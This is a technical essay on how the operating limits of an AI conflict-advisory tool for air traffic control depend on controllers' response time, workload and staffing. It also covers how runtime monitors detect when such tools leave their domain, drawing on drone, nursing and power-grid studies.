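1. A conflict tool will sometimes give wrong advice inside its ODD, and that advice is safe only if the controller catches the mistake.
2. Catching it takes time, skill and attention.
3. All three vary between controllers, and from hour to hour in the same controller.
4. The conditions in which the tool is safe to use therefore depend on the operator.

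The opening premise is slightly too strong, because some wrong advice only lengthens a flight and other safeguards may stop a dangerous instruction that the controller has missed. A colleague may notice it, an alert may sound in the control room, or the pilots may receive an instruction from collision-avoidance equipment to climb or descend. But these are last defences, and a service that routinely relied on them would have little protection left when one failed.

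Some of the tool's mistakes are harder for a controller to catch than others. Almost any controller who looks at the display can see that a suggested turn for the wrong aircraft is useless. A controller needs to know the sector to reject a turn that works only until a third aircraft begins its usual climb. A controller on the telephone to the next sector might accept either suggestion.

A formula shows how much this matters. Let w(x) be the probability that the tool's advice is wrong in conditions x, and c(x, h) the probability that a controller in state h catches a wrong recommendation in time. The probability that a mistake gets through is:

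w(x) · (1 − c(x, h))

Suppose the service tolerates one uncaught mistake in 10,000 recommendations, and 1% of the tool's recommendations are wrong. Controllers then have to catch 99% of its mistakes. If a heavy workload means they catch only 95%, five mistakes in 10,000 recommendations go uncaught, even though the tool's error rate hasn't changed.

The developer could try to compensate by improving the tool until it is wrong in only 0.2% of cases. That would be enough if controllers still caught 95% of the mistakes. But people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) lists this form of complacency among the well-documented effects of badly designed automation. If controllers now caught only 80% of the mistakes, four mistakes per 10,000 cases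 would still get through, and cutting the tool's error rate fivefold would have achieved almost nothing.

### One more minute

The relation between closing speed and detection distance already contains an assumption about the operator, because much of T, the minimum time before loss of separation, is the time a controller needs to judge the advice and speak to the pilot.

A pair of aircraft detected 40 miles apart and closing at 450 knots leaves 4 minutes and 40 seconds. With the same aircraft, weather and software, the pair is inside the ODD by 40 seconds if T is 4 minutes and outside it by 20 seconds if T is 5 minutes.

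The table shows the effect of other values of T, for closing speeds from 300 to 900 knots and detection distances from 40 to 100 miles.

| T (minutes) | Fastest closing speed allowed at 40 miles | Distance required at 450 knots | Share of the speed–distance chart excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 knots | 27.5 miles | 3% |
| 4 | 525 knots | 35 miles | 13% |
| 5 | 420 knots | 42.5 miles | 27% |
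| 6 | 350 knots | 50 miles | 42% |

A cautious developer could set T at 6 minutes for everyone, so that the ODD would be right even for a slow controller on a bad day. But the tool would then withhold advice, or mark it as unsupported, over 42% of the chart, including many conflicts that most controllers could handle comfortably. Setting T at 3 minutes would make the tool much more useful in theory.

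No single value of T is correct, because response times vary. Suppose engineers time 200 responses in a simulator, and 190 take less than 4 minutes. If T is set at 4 minutes, 5% of responses are too slow, and the ODD should state that percentage alongside T. The percentage can still mislead, because slow responses may be concentrated at busy moments. If all ten were among the 20 responses made at the busiest moments, half of those 20 were too slow.

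### In the ODD or in the training manual

One position is that workload, staffing and response time belong in the ODD. Engineers can then test the tool at the limits of these parameters, as they do with traffic count, and the air traffic service knows what it must provide before it switches the tool on. EU law partly supports this position, since it counts people and procedures as part of the service's functional system.

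The opposing view is that the ODD should stay technical, and that people should be dealt with through training and human-factors requirements, such as those for display layout and the wording of warnings. EASA's concept paper has separate objectives for human factors, and air traffic services already control who may work a sector and when they must take a break. Adding the operator to the ODD might duplicate or weaken these arrangements. After an incident, a developer could argue that the tool was outside its ODD because the controller was tired, and that someone else was therefore responsible for its bad advice.

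The difficulty of testing is another reason to leave operators out of the ODD. Suppose an ODD included four mental states, such as workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, each at three levels. Their 3⁴ = 81 combinations would expand a parameter space of 1,000 cells to 81,000. Software could test the original 1,000 overnight, but the larger set would need real controllers, and testers cannot easily produce one who is tired, calm, alert and overloaded at the same time.

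However, an ODD cannot really be purely technical when the tool's advice depends on a person. The four-minute relation is valid only for people who usually respond within four minutes, even though it looks technical. Training and a clearer display might reduce the time they need, but the developer still has to choose a value for T, and leaving the operator out of the description only hides that choice.

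The technical position is stronger on skill. A service can require every controller to complete a course on the tool and pass an assessment, and it can check this once rather than continuously. The ODD then only needs to state that the user holds the qualification. Workload and alertness are harder to handle this way because they can change during a single conflict.

### The operational envelope for ships

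Rødseth, Fjørtoft and colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, have proposed an "operational envelope" for autonomous ships. Like an ODD, it describes operating conditions, but it also divides tasks between the automation and people on board or in a control centre ashore. It specifies how quickly those people have to respond when needed.

For example, a ship's automation might be able to keep the ship safe in open water for 15 minutes without help, while an operator ashore needs 10 minutes to understand the situation and take over. The operator then has enough time. In a narrow strait, the automation might be able to keep it safe for only 3 minutes, so the same ship with the same operator would be outside its envelope. The shipping company could bring it back inside by keeping an officer at the controls during the passage.

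Staffing matters for the same reason. If one operator looks after three ships and two need help at once, the second may wait 10 minutes before the operator can start on it. That ship then needs 20 minutes of safe automatic operation but has only 15. This problem is fairly easy to find when the description assigns tasks to named posts, but it can't be found from limits on wind or visibility.

For an advisory tool, the envelope is a good model for T. The developer could write down who judges the recommendation, who speaks to the pilot, who coordinates with the next sector, and how long all this may take. T can be higher at night if one person does the three jobs that two people share during the day.

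The ship example is a less complete model for catching mistakes, because the ship's operator responds to a request for help, and response time can be measured from that request. A wrong recommendation looks like any other, so a controller who has plenty of time may still not know that there is anything to correct. Enough time to respond is therefore necessary for safety, but response time does not show how often people notice bad advice. To measure that, researchers have to give people bad advice and watch what they do.

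### Early experiments with wrong advice

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports one such experiment. Software is brittle if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails badly in others. The participants were aviation professionals who had to reroute flights around bad weather with the help of a planning tool.

The research compared different ways of dividing the work between users and the computer. In the least automated version, users sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. In another, users set constraints and the computer looked for a route that met them. The most automated version also suggested a route at the start. When that suggestion was poor, users who received it were more likely to choose a poor route than users who had to explore the problem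 themselves.

An early suggestion seems to affect which parts of the problem people examine, and so weakens the check meant to catch a bad suggestion. A conflict tool could let the controller study the traffic before it displays a turn, but this would use up time. The pair at 450 knots and 40 miles, with T at 4 minutes, has only 40 seconds to spare. The tool could wait 30 seconds, but waiting a minute would put the pair outside the ODD.

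Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) covers a case closer to the conflict tool. In two experiments, experienced controllers managed simulated traffic with and without an aid that detected conflicts. The aircraft had more freedom than usual to choose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the experiment with an imperfect aid, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without the aid.

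This last result matters for the ODD because it means the tool changes the operator. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did not find the tool's omissions at the same rate as they found conflicts unaided, so a service cannot estimate the probability c from unaided performance. It has to measure c with people who are using the tool, preferably after they have used it long enough to develop habits.

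Both experiments are old, and neither tested a modern learned component. Their results depend on how people react to advice, though, so they remain relevant as software improves. Better software makes mistakes rarer, which could help or hinder the operator who has to catch them.

### Misleading AI in a study of nurses

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a much larger experiment evaluating three AI tools designed to support nurses. The experiment included more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and used ten historical patient cases.

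According to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), accurate recommendations improved people's performance and misleading ones made it worse. Explanations of the AI's output did not consistently make up for the harm. This is a problem for the common control-room plan of displaying the reasons for a recommendation and relying on the controller to reject it if the reasons are bad. An explanation takes time to read and may make a wrong answer more convincing.

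Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for using AI in such settings. Developers should evaluate people and AI together, and across the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak. Tests limited to good advice would have shown only the benefit, not the harm.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to air traffic controllers, because most participants were students, while a controller working alone in a sector has a licence. The 12 licensed nurses are too few to show that experience protects people from misleading advice. Even if such advice had fooled none of them, the rate among similar nurses could have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

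The tasks also differ in ways that could favour either group. A patient's deterioration can be ambiguous, whereas a controller can measure the distance between two tracks and calculate whether they will pass 5 miles apart. Traffic also keeps moving, so a bad turn may become visible within a minute or two. But a controller has limited time to respond, unlike someone reviewing a historical case. The controller is also handling the rest of the sector, whereas the instructors who graded Bluebird's agents mainly had to watch for mistakes.

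The effect probably has the same direction in air traffic control, because Metzger and Parasuraman found something similar with experienced controllers. Its size does not carry over, so a developer cannot take the value of c for a conflict tool from the nursing results and would have to measure it with relevant controllers, traffic and advice.

Such a trial would need many sessions. Suppose engineers plant one wrong recommendation in each of 60 sessions, and controllers catch 57. The observed catch rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, controllers would miss between one and 14 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 299 planted mistakes in a row. At one mistake per 40-minute session, that would take qualified controllers about 200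 hours.

The result might still be too optimistic. If the tool makes 20 recommendations in a session, one planted mistake makes 5% of its advice wrong, compared with the 1% assumed in service. Controllers may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. Engineers could plant mistakes less often, but would then need more sessions.

### CODA, an assistant that responds to the controller's state

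A system could measure the operator and adjust itself instead of setting a fixed limit for every operator. CODA, a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, developed such a system for en-route controllers. Bonelli (2025) explains in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that the system assesses present and predicted traffic, the controller's tasks and the controller's mental state (workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance), then proposes that an AI assistant take over certain tasks or flights.

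CODA goes beyond a Level 1 tool because it reallocates work. It does not supply the assistants, which were outside the project's scope. It is relevant here because it uses operator state as an operating condition, with explicit rules for what happens when that state changes.

Veyrié and colleagues describe these rules. CODA has three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|
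| Manual | Monitors the situation and gives information | Keeps every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over a task and notifies the controller | Vetoes the change or takes the task back |

CODA chooses its mode based on traffic, task load and the controller's apparent need for support. It rates each as low, medium or high, scored from 1 to 3, both now and in the near future. It then takes a weighted average of the two scores for each factor and uses the highest of the three averages. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give an average of 2.5. If that were the highest average, and the thresholds were 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.7 for Proactive-Strong, CODA would recommend help but not start it. CODA uses different thresholds for moving up and down, along with minimum waiting times,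 to avoid switching back and forth between modes.

CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong if the estimate of the operator's mental state is missing or has low confidence. One of the published transition rules also returns it from Proactive-Light to Manual when the estimate is lost. Taken literally, this rule means that a loose sensor could remove help in the middle of a traffic peak. The accompanying text would allow Proactive-Light to continue on traffic and task load alone, so the rule may only need rewording, but the case is worth testing.

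CODA also leaves all conflict detection and resolution to controllers. It may suggest a speed change to smooth traffic flow but not to keep two aircraft apart, and it may not take over a flight involved in a suspected conflict. A good result for CODA therefore cannot show that a tired controller would be safe with a tool that recommends conflict resolutions.

### Four controllers in Madrid

Four controllers took part in CODA's final trial in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. They worked at a realistic workstation and spoke to people playing the pilots. Yellow circles marked the flights the AI was handling. In one scenario traffic grew steadily, in another it fell after a busy period, and in a third it had two sudden peaks. The prototype could reallocate only whole flights, either automatically or after the controller approved.

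The team recorded physiological signals, including the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG). It also collected questionnaires on subjects such as trust and awareness of the traffic, and system logs of trajectories, safety and clearances. Bonelli combines the three kinds of data into an index called the human-machine performance envelope, which covers the operator's mental state, the interaction between operator and AI, and the results of their work.

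| Measure | Result that Bonelli reports |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and awareness of the situation | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts during peak traffic | Fewer |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| En-route throughput | No measurable effect |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable effect |

The most interesting result is that workload did not change, since the system was built partly to avoid workload peaks. Bonelli attributes this to the time needed to learn the system and the extra work of monitoring flights that the AI was handling. If the second explanation is right, practice may not remove the problem, because controllers who still monitor the flights they hand over have only replaced one kind of work with another.

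An earlier summary from CODA lists workload among the improvements. That summary covers a workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the final trial, which may explain why it differs from Bonelli's account. Bonelli's account is more specific, so it is the better guide to the final trial.

Four controllers are a very small sample for both the positive and the null results. If a measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four controllers would improve in one trial out of 16. Repeated measurements give more detail about the same four people but do not increase the number of controllers. The trial could also have missed a real change in workload or throughput. Bonelli may be right that CODA will probably increase capacity, but the trial did not measure such an increase.

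The results also don't show whether measuring the controllers' mental state helped. An assistant that took over flights whenever traffic exceeded a fixed level might have reduced conflicts just as much. Bonelli does not report the comparison needed to find out, which would use the same traffic and the same assistant but trigger the assistant by traffic alone in some sessions and by traffic and mental state together in others.

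Bonelli argues that the performance envelope could let automation adapt to each operator's limits instead of relying on fixed thresholds. As a research measure, the index usefully combines data that people often study separately. It would be difficult to use as a live limit, because a controller cannot fill in a questionnaire during a conflict. A poor score could also have several causes, including a tired controller, a confusing display or bad advice, and each needs a different remedy.

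### Can operator state serve as a limit?

To use a mental state as an ODD condition, the service would need to measure it quickly, measure it for each individual controller, and know which values are dangerous. All three requirements present problems.

An operator's workload can be dangerously low as well as dangerously high. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 articles on controllers' vigilance, reports that performance suffers at both extremes and that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish them. This matters because the two conditions need opposite remedies. Taking flights away may help an overloaded controller, but it gives a bored one even less reason to watch the display.

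*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a safe region defined by several human factors together, in which one bad factor may be tolerable if the others compensate. A controller with a high workload might still perform well when rested and fully aware of the traffic. A separate limit on workload would exclude that controller, while separate limits on workload and fatigue could admit someone who was just below both and performing badly. The ODD would need to specify a relation between the factors, as with closing speed and distance.

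CODA's rule uses only the highest score, so it does not account for such compensation. This is reasonable for offering help, since an unnecessary offer does little harm. It would be a poor way to decide when to withdraw a conflict tool's advice, because one high score could deprive a capable controller of help at a busy moment.

*A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible starting point for the missing relation. The model, developed for CODA, distinguishes the mental resources a task demands from those the controller has available. If a traffic situation demands 60 units on an arbitrary scale, a controller with 80 available at the start of a shift can manage it, but the same controller with 55 available two hours later cannot. The condition "demand no greater than supply" would describe both cases,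 while any fixed traffic limit would be wrong for one of them. The model is so far more a framework than a measurement, and Cañas and colleagues describe their simulations as only partly validating its initial parameters.

Measurement accuracy is also a problem. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites EEG studies that classified pilots' states correctly in about 75% to 86% of cases, mostly in simulated flight. Suppose a detector for controllers correctly classifies 86% of both overloaded and other minutes, and a controller is overloaded 5% of the time. In 1,000 minutes, it will detect 43 of the 50 overloaded minutes and raise 133 false alarms in the other 950. About a quarter of its alarms will be correct, and it will raise about eight false alarms an hour.

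Averaging over several minutes would remove some of these errors, but probably not persistent ones caused by a slipped sensor or a detector that works poorly for a particular person. It would also delay the warning. For the pair at 450 knots, a three-minute average would use up most of the available time.

Laboratory accuracy may also overstate what the sensors add. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* reports an experiment that varied the workload of 41 licensed controllers by changing the traffic in a simulator, since live traffic could not be manipulated. The design is sensible for testing whether brain signals respond to workload. But if a detector learns only to distinguish heavy traffic from light traffic, the service could count the aircraft instead. The sensors would be worth including in an ODD if they could detect when two controllers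 with the same traffic were coping differently. Testing this requires holding traffic constant while the controllers' performance varies.

Bonelli reports that EEG assessed all the monitored states reliably in real time, but that predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than those of workload and fatigue. Both measurement and prediction matter for an adaptive assistant, which has to act before the controller is overloaded. The reliable measurements are encouraging, but they come from a week-long trial with four people, which is far from enough to show that readings will be correct for every controller on every shift. *DMG-GCN*, which presents a newer method of reading controllers' workload from EEG, still treats accurate and fast decoding as a prerequisite for this kind of support.

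For now, the evidence favours using mental-state measurements to design and test tools, and perhaps to offer help that the controller can refuse, but it does not support including a limit on brain activity in an ODD. Response time, staffing and time on duty are better candidates for limits. Engineers can time responses in simulation with an ordinary clock, and a supervisor can see who is on duty and when they last had a break.

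These parameters are only substitutes for what the service wants to know, and a fresh controller with a colleague alongside can still miss a wrong recommendation. But the parameters can change the ODD in a way that people understand. Suppose trials show that two controllers sharing a sector need 4 minutes to deal with a recommendation, and one working alone needs 5. The pair of aircraft closing at 450 knots from 40 miles is inside the ODD while both controllers are on duty, but outside it when one controller leaves for a break, even though the traffic display is unchanged.

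## Detecting that the tool has left its domain, and what follows

The tool may leave its domain without any sign on the traffic display, as when one of two controllers goes on a break, so it needs a way to detect the exit and report it in time.

### Three monitors and what each can miss

A monitor is software that runs alongside the tool and checks whether anyone should still rely on its advice. An ODD check compares measured parameters with the written limits. An out-of-distribution detector compares the learned component's inputs with its training data and flags inputs that look unfamiliar, even if no written limit covers the difference. The kernel affinity score could serve this purpose if its anchor points came from the training data. An outcome check compares the tool's earlier predictions with what happened.

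| Monitor | What would set it off in a conflict tool | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 16 aircraft in a sector with a limit of 15 | Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures, and failures inside the ODD |
| Out-of-distribution detector | A mixture of climbing and level traffic that was rare in training | Wrong inputs that look ordinary |
| Outcome check | An aircraft a mile from its predicted position | Errors that have not yet had time to show, and predictions that the controller's own action has made untestable |

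In the earlier case, REK0365 flies at 460 knots when the tool predicts 440. The first two monitors raise no alert because the wind error is within the ODD and a crossing pair resembles the training data. After three minutes, the aircraft is a mile ahead of its predicted position. An outcome check with a tolerance of one mile would detect the error then, about 12 minutes before PRE0405 reaches the crossing point.

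The outcome check can't fully test the predictions that matter most, which are the ones that lead a controller to intervene. If the tool predicts that two aircraft will pass 3.3 miles apart and the controller turns one of them, nobody learns whether 3.3 miles was right. Engineers can compare predicted and actual positions up to the turn, but they can't check the predicted conflict.

### A taped lens on a drone

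*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test at DLR in which two monitors disagreed. A drone stood in for an air taxi, and a learned component searched camera images for people on the landing site, using mannequins as stand-ins. The component's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set geographical boundary.

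For the last of 12 flights, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The flight was planned at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and angle were all inside the ODD. The images were badly blurred. Three of the four image properties that the team measured (brightness, saturation and entropy) hardly differed from those of normal flights. The fourth, the amount of edges in the image, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it.

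A threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. But the team found the gap by analysing recorded images afterwards. Three layers of tape are also a severe fault, and images from a slightly dirty lens might fall between the groups. A detector that measured only the other three properties would probably have missed even the tape.

The same flights show how an ODD check can help by excluding images outside the ODD. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 images by hand and measured precision, the share of detections that were correct, and recall, the share of mannequins that the component found. Over all flights, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.51. Without the images outside the ODD, they rose to 0.96 and 0.87. The size of the gain depends on the mix of flights, and the team had planned six of the 12 to break at least one limit. The component still missed 13% of the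 mannequins inside the ODD, where an ODD check would give no warning.

### From a written limit to a running check

Another DLR paper, *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes how to turn ODD limits into monitoring software. The process starts with a model of everything relevant to the operation, from rainfall to the drone's own state. An engineer selects the ranges that form the ODD and exports them as a YAML file. A program then translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams, with one trigger for each limit. For height, the file contains limits of 20 and 50 metres and warning bounds of 25 and 45 metres.

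The engineer still has to match each parameter to a recorded signal by hand. The ODD gives height in metres above the ground, but the drone's log records it in millimetres above sea level. The published triggers are at 200, 205, 225 and 230 metres, which fits ground 180 metres above sea level. If someone forgot to convert the units, the monitor would report a violation constantly and someone would soon notice the mistake. A wrong ground height is more dangerous. If the engineer entered 170 metres instead of 180, the drone could descend to 12 metres above the ground without setting off the lower trigger.

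The team checked the triggers against logs from real drone flights and from simulated flights in which a script pushed an airliner past its limits. This can test whether the monitor applies the limits correctly but not whether the limits are right.

Some parameters have no direct sensor. Cloudiness may have to come from an external weather service, and the number of controllers on duty would have to come from a staffing system. If such a source fails, the monitor cannot determine whether the situation is inside the ODD, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the learned component cannot then be used safely. A monitor therefore needs a third result, "unknown", which the tool should treat as an exit from the ODD.

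Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, are extending this work so that one ODD model produces both the test scenarios and the monitor. Changing a limit in the model then changes it in both, which removes a common source of error. However, a parameter missing from the model will also be missing from the scenarios and the monitor. The work is in progress, and they report no measurements.

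### How many warnings are true

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of situations are outside the ODD, and that the monitor detects 95% of them but also flags 2% of the situations inside. In 10,000 situations, the results are:

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| No warning | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

Only 95 of the 293 warnings are true, or about a third. In general, if r is the share of situations outside the ODD, s the share of those that the monitor detects and f the share of inside situations that it flags, the share of true warnings is:

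r · s / (r · s + (1 − r) · f)

The share of warnings that are true depends heavily on r. With the same monitor, it is 71% if 5% of situations are outside the ODD, but less than 5% if only 0.1% are. An ODD that live traffic rarely leaves is good for the service, but it makes each warning less likely to be true. When r is 1%, the developer has to reduce f from 2% to just under 1% for half the warnings to be true, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be true.

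If each situation lasts a minute, an eight-hour day brings about 14 warnings, of which nine or ten are false. A controller who checks the first few and finds nothing wrong has good reason to check the next one less carefully. Suppose the controller acts on only 60% of warnings. The monitor still detects 95 exits in 100, but the controller responds to only 57. Now suppose a less sensitive monitor detects 80% of exits and flags 0.2% of situations inside the domain, so that about four in five of its warnings are true. If the controller then acted on 95% of them, the controller would respond to 76 exits in 100, which would make the less sensitive monitor safer.

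The same arithmetic limits how many monitors a developer can usefully combine. In the drone software, the output counts as trustworthy only if neither the ODD check nor the out-of-distribution detector raises a flag. If a conflict tool combined three monitors this way, each independently flagging 2% of situations inside the domain, it would give a false warning in almost 6% of those situations. Even if the three together detected every exit from the domain, only about 15% of the warnings would be true.

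### Warning before the exit

If the tool warns only when it leaves its domain, no time is reserved for the controller to replace the unsupported advice or for a supervisor to split the sector.

DLR's warning bounds give earlier notice by leaving a margin inside each limit, but the amount of time a fixed margin gives can vary. Suppose a conflict tool has a limit of 15 aircraft and warns at 13, so three more arrivals will take it outside its domain. If no aircraft leaves, the controller has six minutes when one enters every two minutes, but only 90 seconds when one enters every 30 seconds. Setting the warning by the predicted time to the exit would be better, and Torens and colleagues suggest allowing for the time a person needs to respond.

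Flight plans already provide a forecast of the traffic count. Where no such forecast exists, a monitor could learn to make one. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to train monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

Earlier warnings are more often wrong, because some situations ease before they reach the limit. If a sector with 13 aircraft reaches 16 only half the time, half of the early warnings given at 13 will not be followed by an exit from the domain. The display can help by distinguishing "may leave the domain in six minutes" from "outside the domain now", since a controller can accept that a forecast sometimes fails.

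### Power-grid agents that must warn of their own failure

The best numerical evidence on early warnings comes from power grids. Grid operators have to keep the current in every transmission line below the level that would overheat it. When one line fails, its power shifts to others and may overload them, and the failures can spread and cause a blackout. Operators can reroute power cheaply by switching connections, or pay generators to change their output. In 2019 RTE, the French grid operator, launched a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" to find out whether reinforcement learning could help (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Competitors submit software agents that run a simulated grid in five-minute steps.

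These agents act on the grid themselves, so they go beyond Level 1. But the 2021 edition also scored them on warning a human operator before they failed. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. An opponent disconnected one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent could raise an alarm that named one of three regions of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so an agent needed 16 hours to recover one alarm.

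An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave the operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. With m the number of minutes between alarm and blackout, the paper gives the score as:

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − m| / 25) · F

F is 1 if the alarm names the right region and 0.67 if it does not. A blackout without a valid alarm scores −200, and a week without a blackout scores 100. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

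About 100 people took part. The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout.

| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Blackouts with an alarm only 10 minutes before | 3 | 3 |
| Blackouts with an alarm 75 minutes before | 0 | 1 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one alarm left | 1.5% | 10% |
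| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The valid alarms were less informative than these counts suggest, because only one of the nine appears to have named the right region. If so, an operator who trusted the other eight would have started by looking in the wrong place. This inference rests on the published scores for individual blackouts, which do not fit the formula but all fit a version in which the fraction is squared. In that version, an alarm 45 minutes ahead in the wrong region scores 100 · (1 − 0.16) · 2/3 = 56, which is the published value.

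Many alarms were also not followed by a blackout. The winning agent ran the grid for about 130 simulated days and raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in total, while five blackouts had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. But only the budget limited the number of alarms. The scoring did little to discourage needless ones, because a week without a blackout earned the full 100 points however many the agent had raised.

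Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in failure. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing and in 10 for an agent that simulated its actions and chose the best. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, gave valid alarms in 21 and 13 scenarios respectively. The more capable agent was harder to monitor because it solved the obvious problems, and its remaining failures came with less warning. Developers who improve a conflict tool should therefore expect to retune its monitor.

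The 2023 edition used a larger grid, with 118 substations, and agents were meant to raise an alert whenever they might be unable to handle the loss of a line in the next hour. According to the scoring code in Grid2Op (2023), the simulator used in the competitions, alerts counted for 25% of the total score, operation for 60% and the use of renewable energy for 15%. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, gives the company's alert score as 61.13, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. If only operation and renewables had counted, the runner-up would have won.

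In a separate track, Artelys ran its agent on a more realistic simulator. The score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. That score excludes alerts, so it doesn't measure whether an agent's warnings remain accurate when the simulation becomes more realistic. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the reward for alerts is zero except when an attack or a blackout occurs. An alert before a quiet hour therefore goes unscored, although a real operator would have had to read it.

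Neither competition showed warnings to real operators. The attention budget is a reasonable first model of an operator, but nobody has established that a person's willingness to respond recovers at 1.5 alarms a day.

### AI4REALNET on grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a European project begun in October 2023, works on power grids, railways and air traffic. It takes up the idea of an assistant that calls for help when it needs it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues set out eight functions for such an assistant. One continuously checks the AI's behaviour for anomalies, and another selects how the human and the AI should interact. Of the three fields, they found decisions most similar in rail and air traffic, which gives some reason to expect that methods will transfer between those two.

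They also describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission operator. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This may reduce overreliance, because operators have to examine the problem to compare the options, but comparing them takes time that an operator may not have when a conflict is 40 miles away.

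The project's platform combines Grid2Op, learned agents, a display for operators and an alarm function, according to slides from AI4REALNET (2026). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. Software "perturbation agents" imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and protocols cover operators' workload and trust. The project could test warnings on people, which the competitions did not do. So far, the evidence shows how the project plans to test its assistants, but not how often they warn in time. The project runs until 31 March 2027, according to AIODP, a European platform for AI research.

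### Four responses to an exit

Once a monitor has detected an exit, the tool can respond in several ways, each with a risk of its own.

| Response | What the controller still has | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The advice, marked as unsupported | The controller follows it anyway |
| Withhold advice | A message that no advice is available | The controller loses advice that may have been good |
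| Fall back to a simpler tool | Output from conventional software | The simpler tool shares the fault that caused the exit |
| Hand over the whole task | The traffic display | The workload jumps when traffic is already difficult |

A warning preserves the most information and relies most on the controller's judgement. In the experiments with nurses, explanations did not reliably undo the harm of misleading advice, which suggests that a label on a bad recommendation is a weak safeguard. A warning works better if the controller can easily check the facts. In DLR's drone software, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitor flagged in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image as well and can look for people in it.

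Withholding advice is safer when the inputs are wrong. If the surveillance feed has frozen, a recommendation based on it can only distract the controller. Withholding is harder to justify when a 16th aircraft enters the sector, since the tool may still work well and the controller is busy.

A simpler tool can take over if it has a wider domain. A conventional program that checks one pair of aircraft works the same way whether the sector holds 15 aircraft or 18. But it probably uses the same surveillance feed and flight plans as the learned component, so it would not help with the frozen feed. Controllers also need practice with it, or they will first use it in an emergency.

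Handing over the whole task is the most demanding response. Suppose that six conflicts arise in ten minutes, and that each takes the controller one minute with the tool's advice and two minutes without. Losing the tool increases the work from 6 minutes to 12, but only 10 are available. The service can avoid this by acting on the early warning, for instance by splitting the sector or delaying traffic, to keep the tool inside its ODD. This is often better than any of the four responses.

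The tool also needs a rule for resuming advice after an exit. If the count moves between 15 and 16 all afternoon, a lower threshold for resuming and a waiting time, like CODA's, would stop advice from appearing and disappearing every few minutes. For example, advice might resume only after the count had stayed at 13 or below for five minutes. Torens and colleagues ask whether a component should be allowed back at all after an exit. Excluding it permanently would be cautious, but would make a tool that leaves its ODD every day of little use.

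### Revising the domain in service

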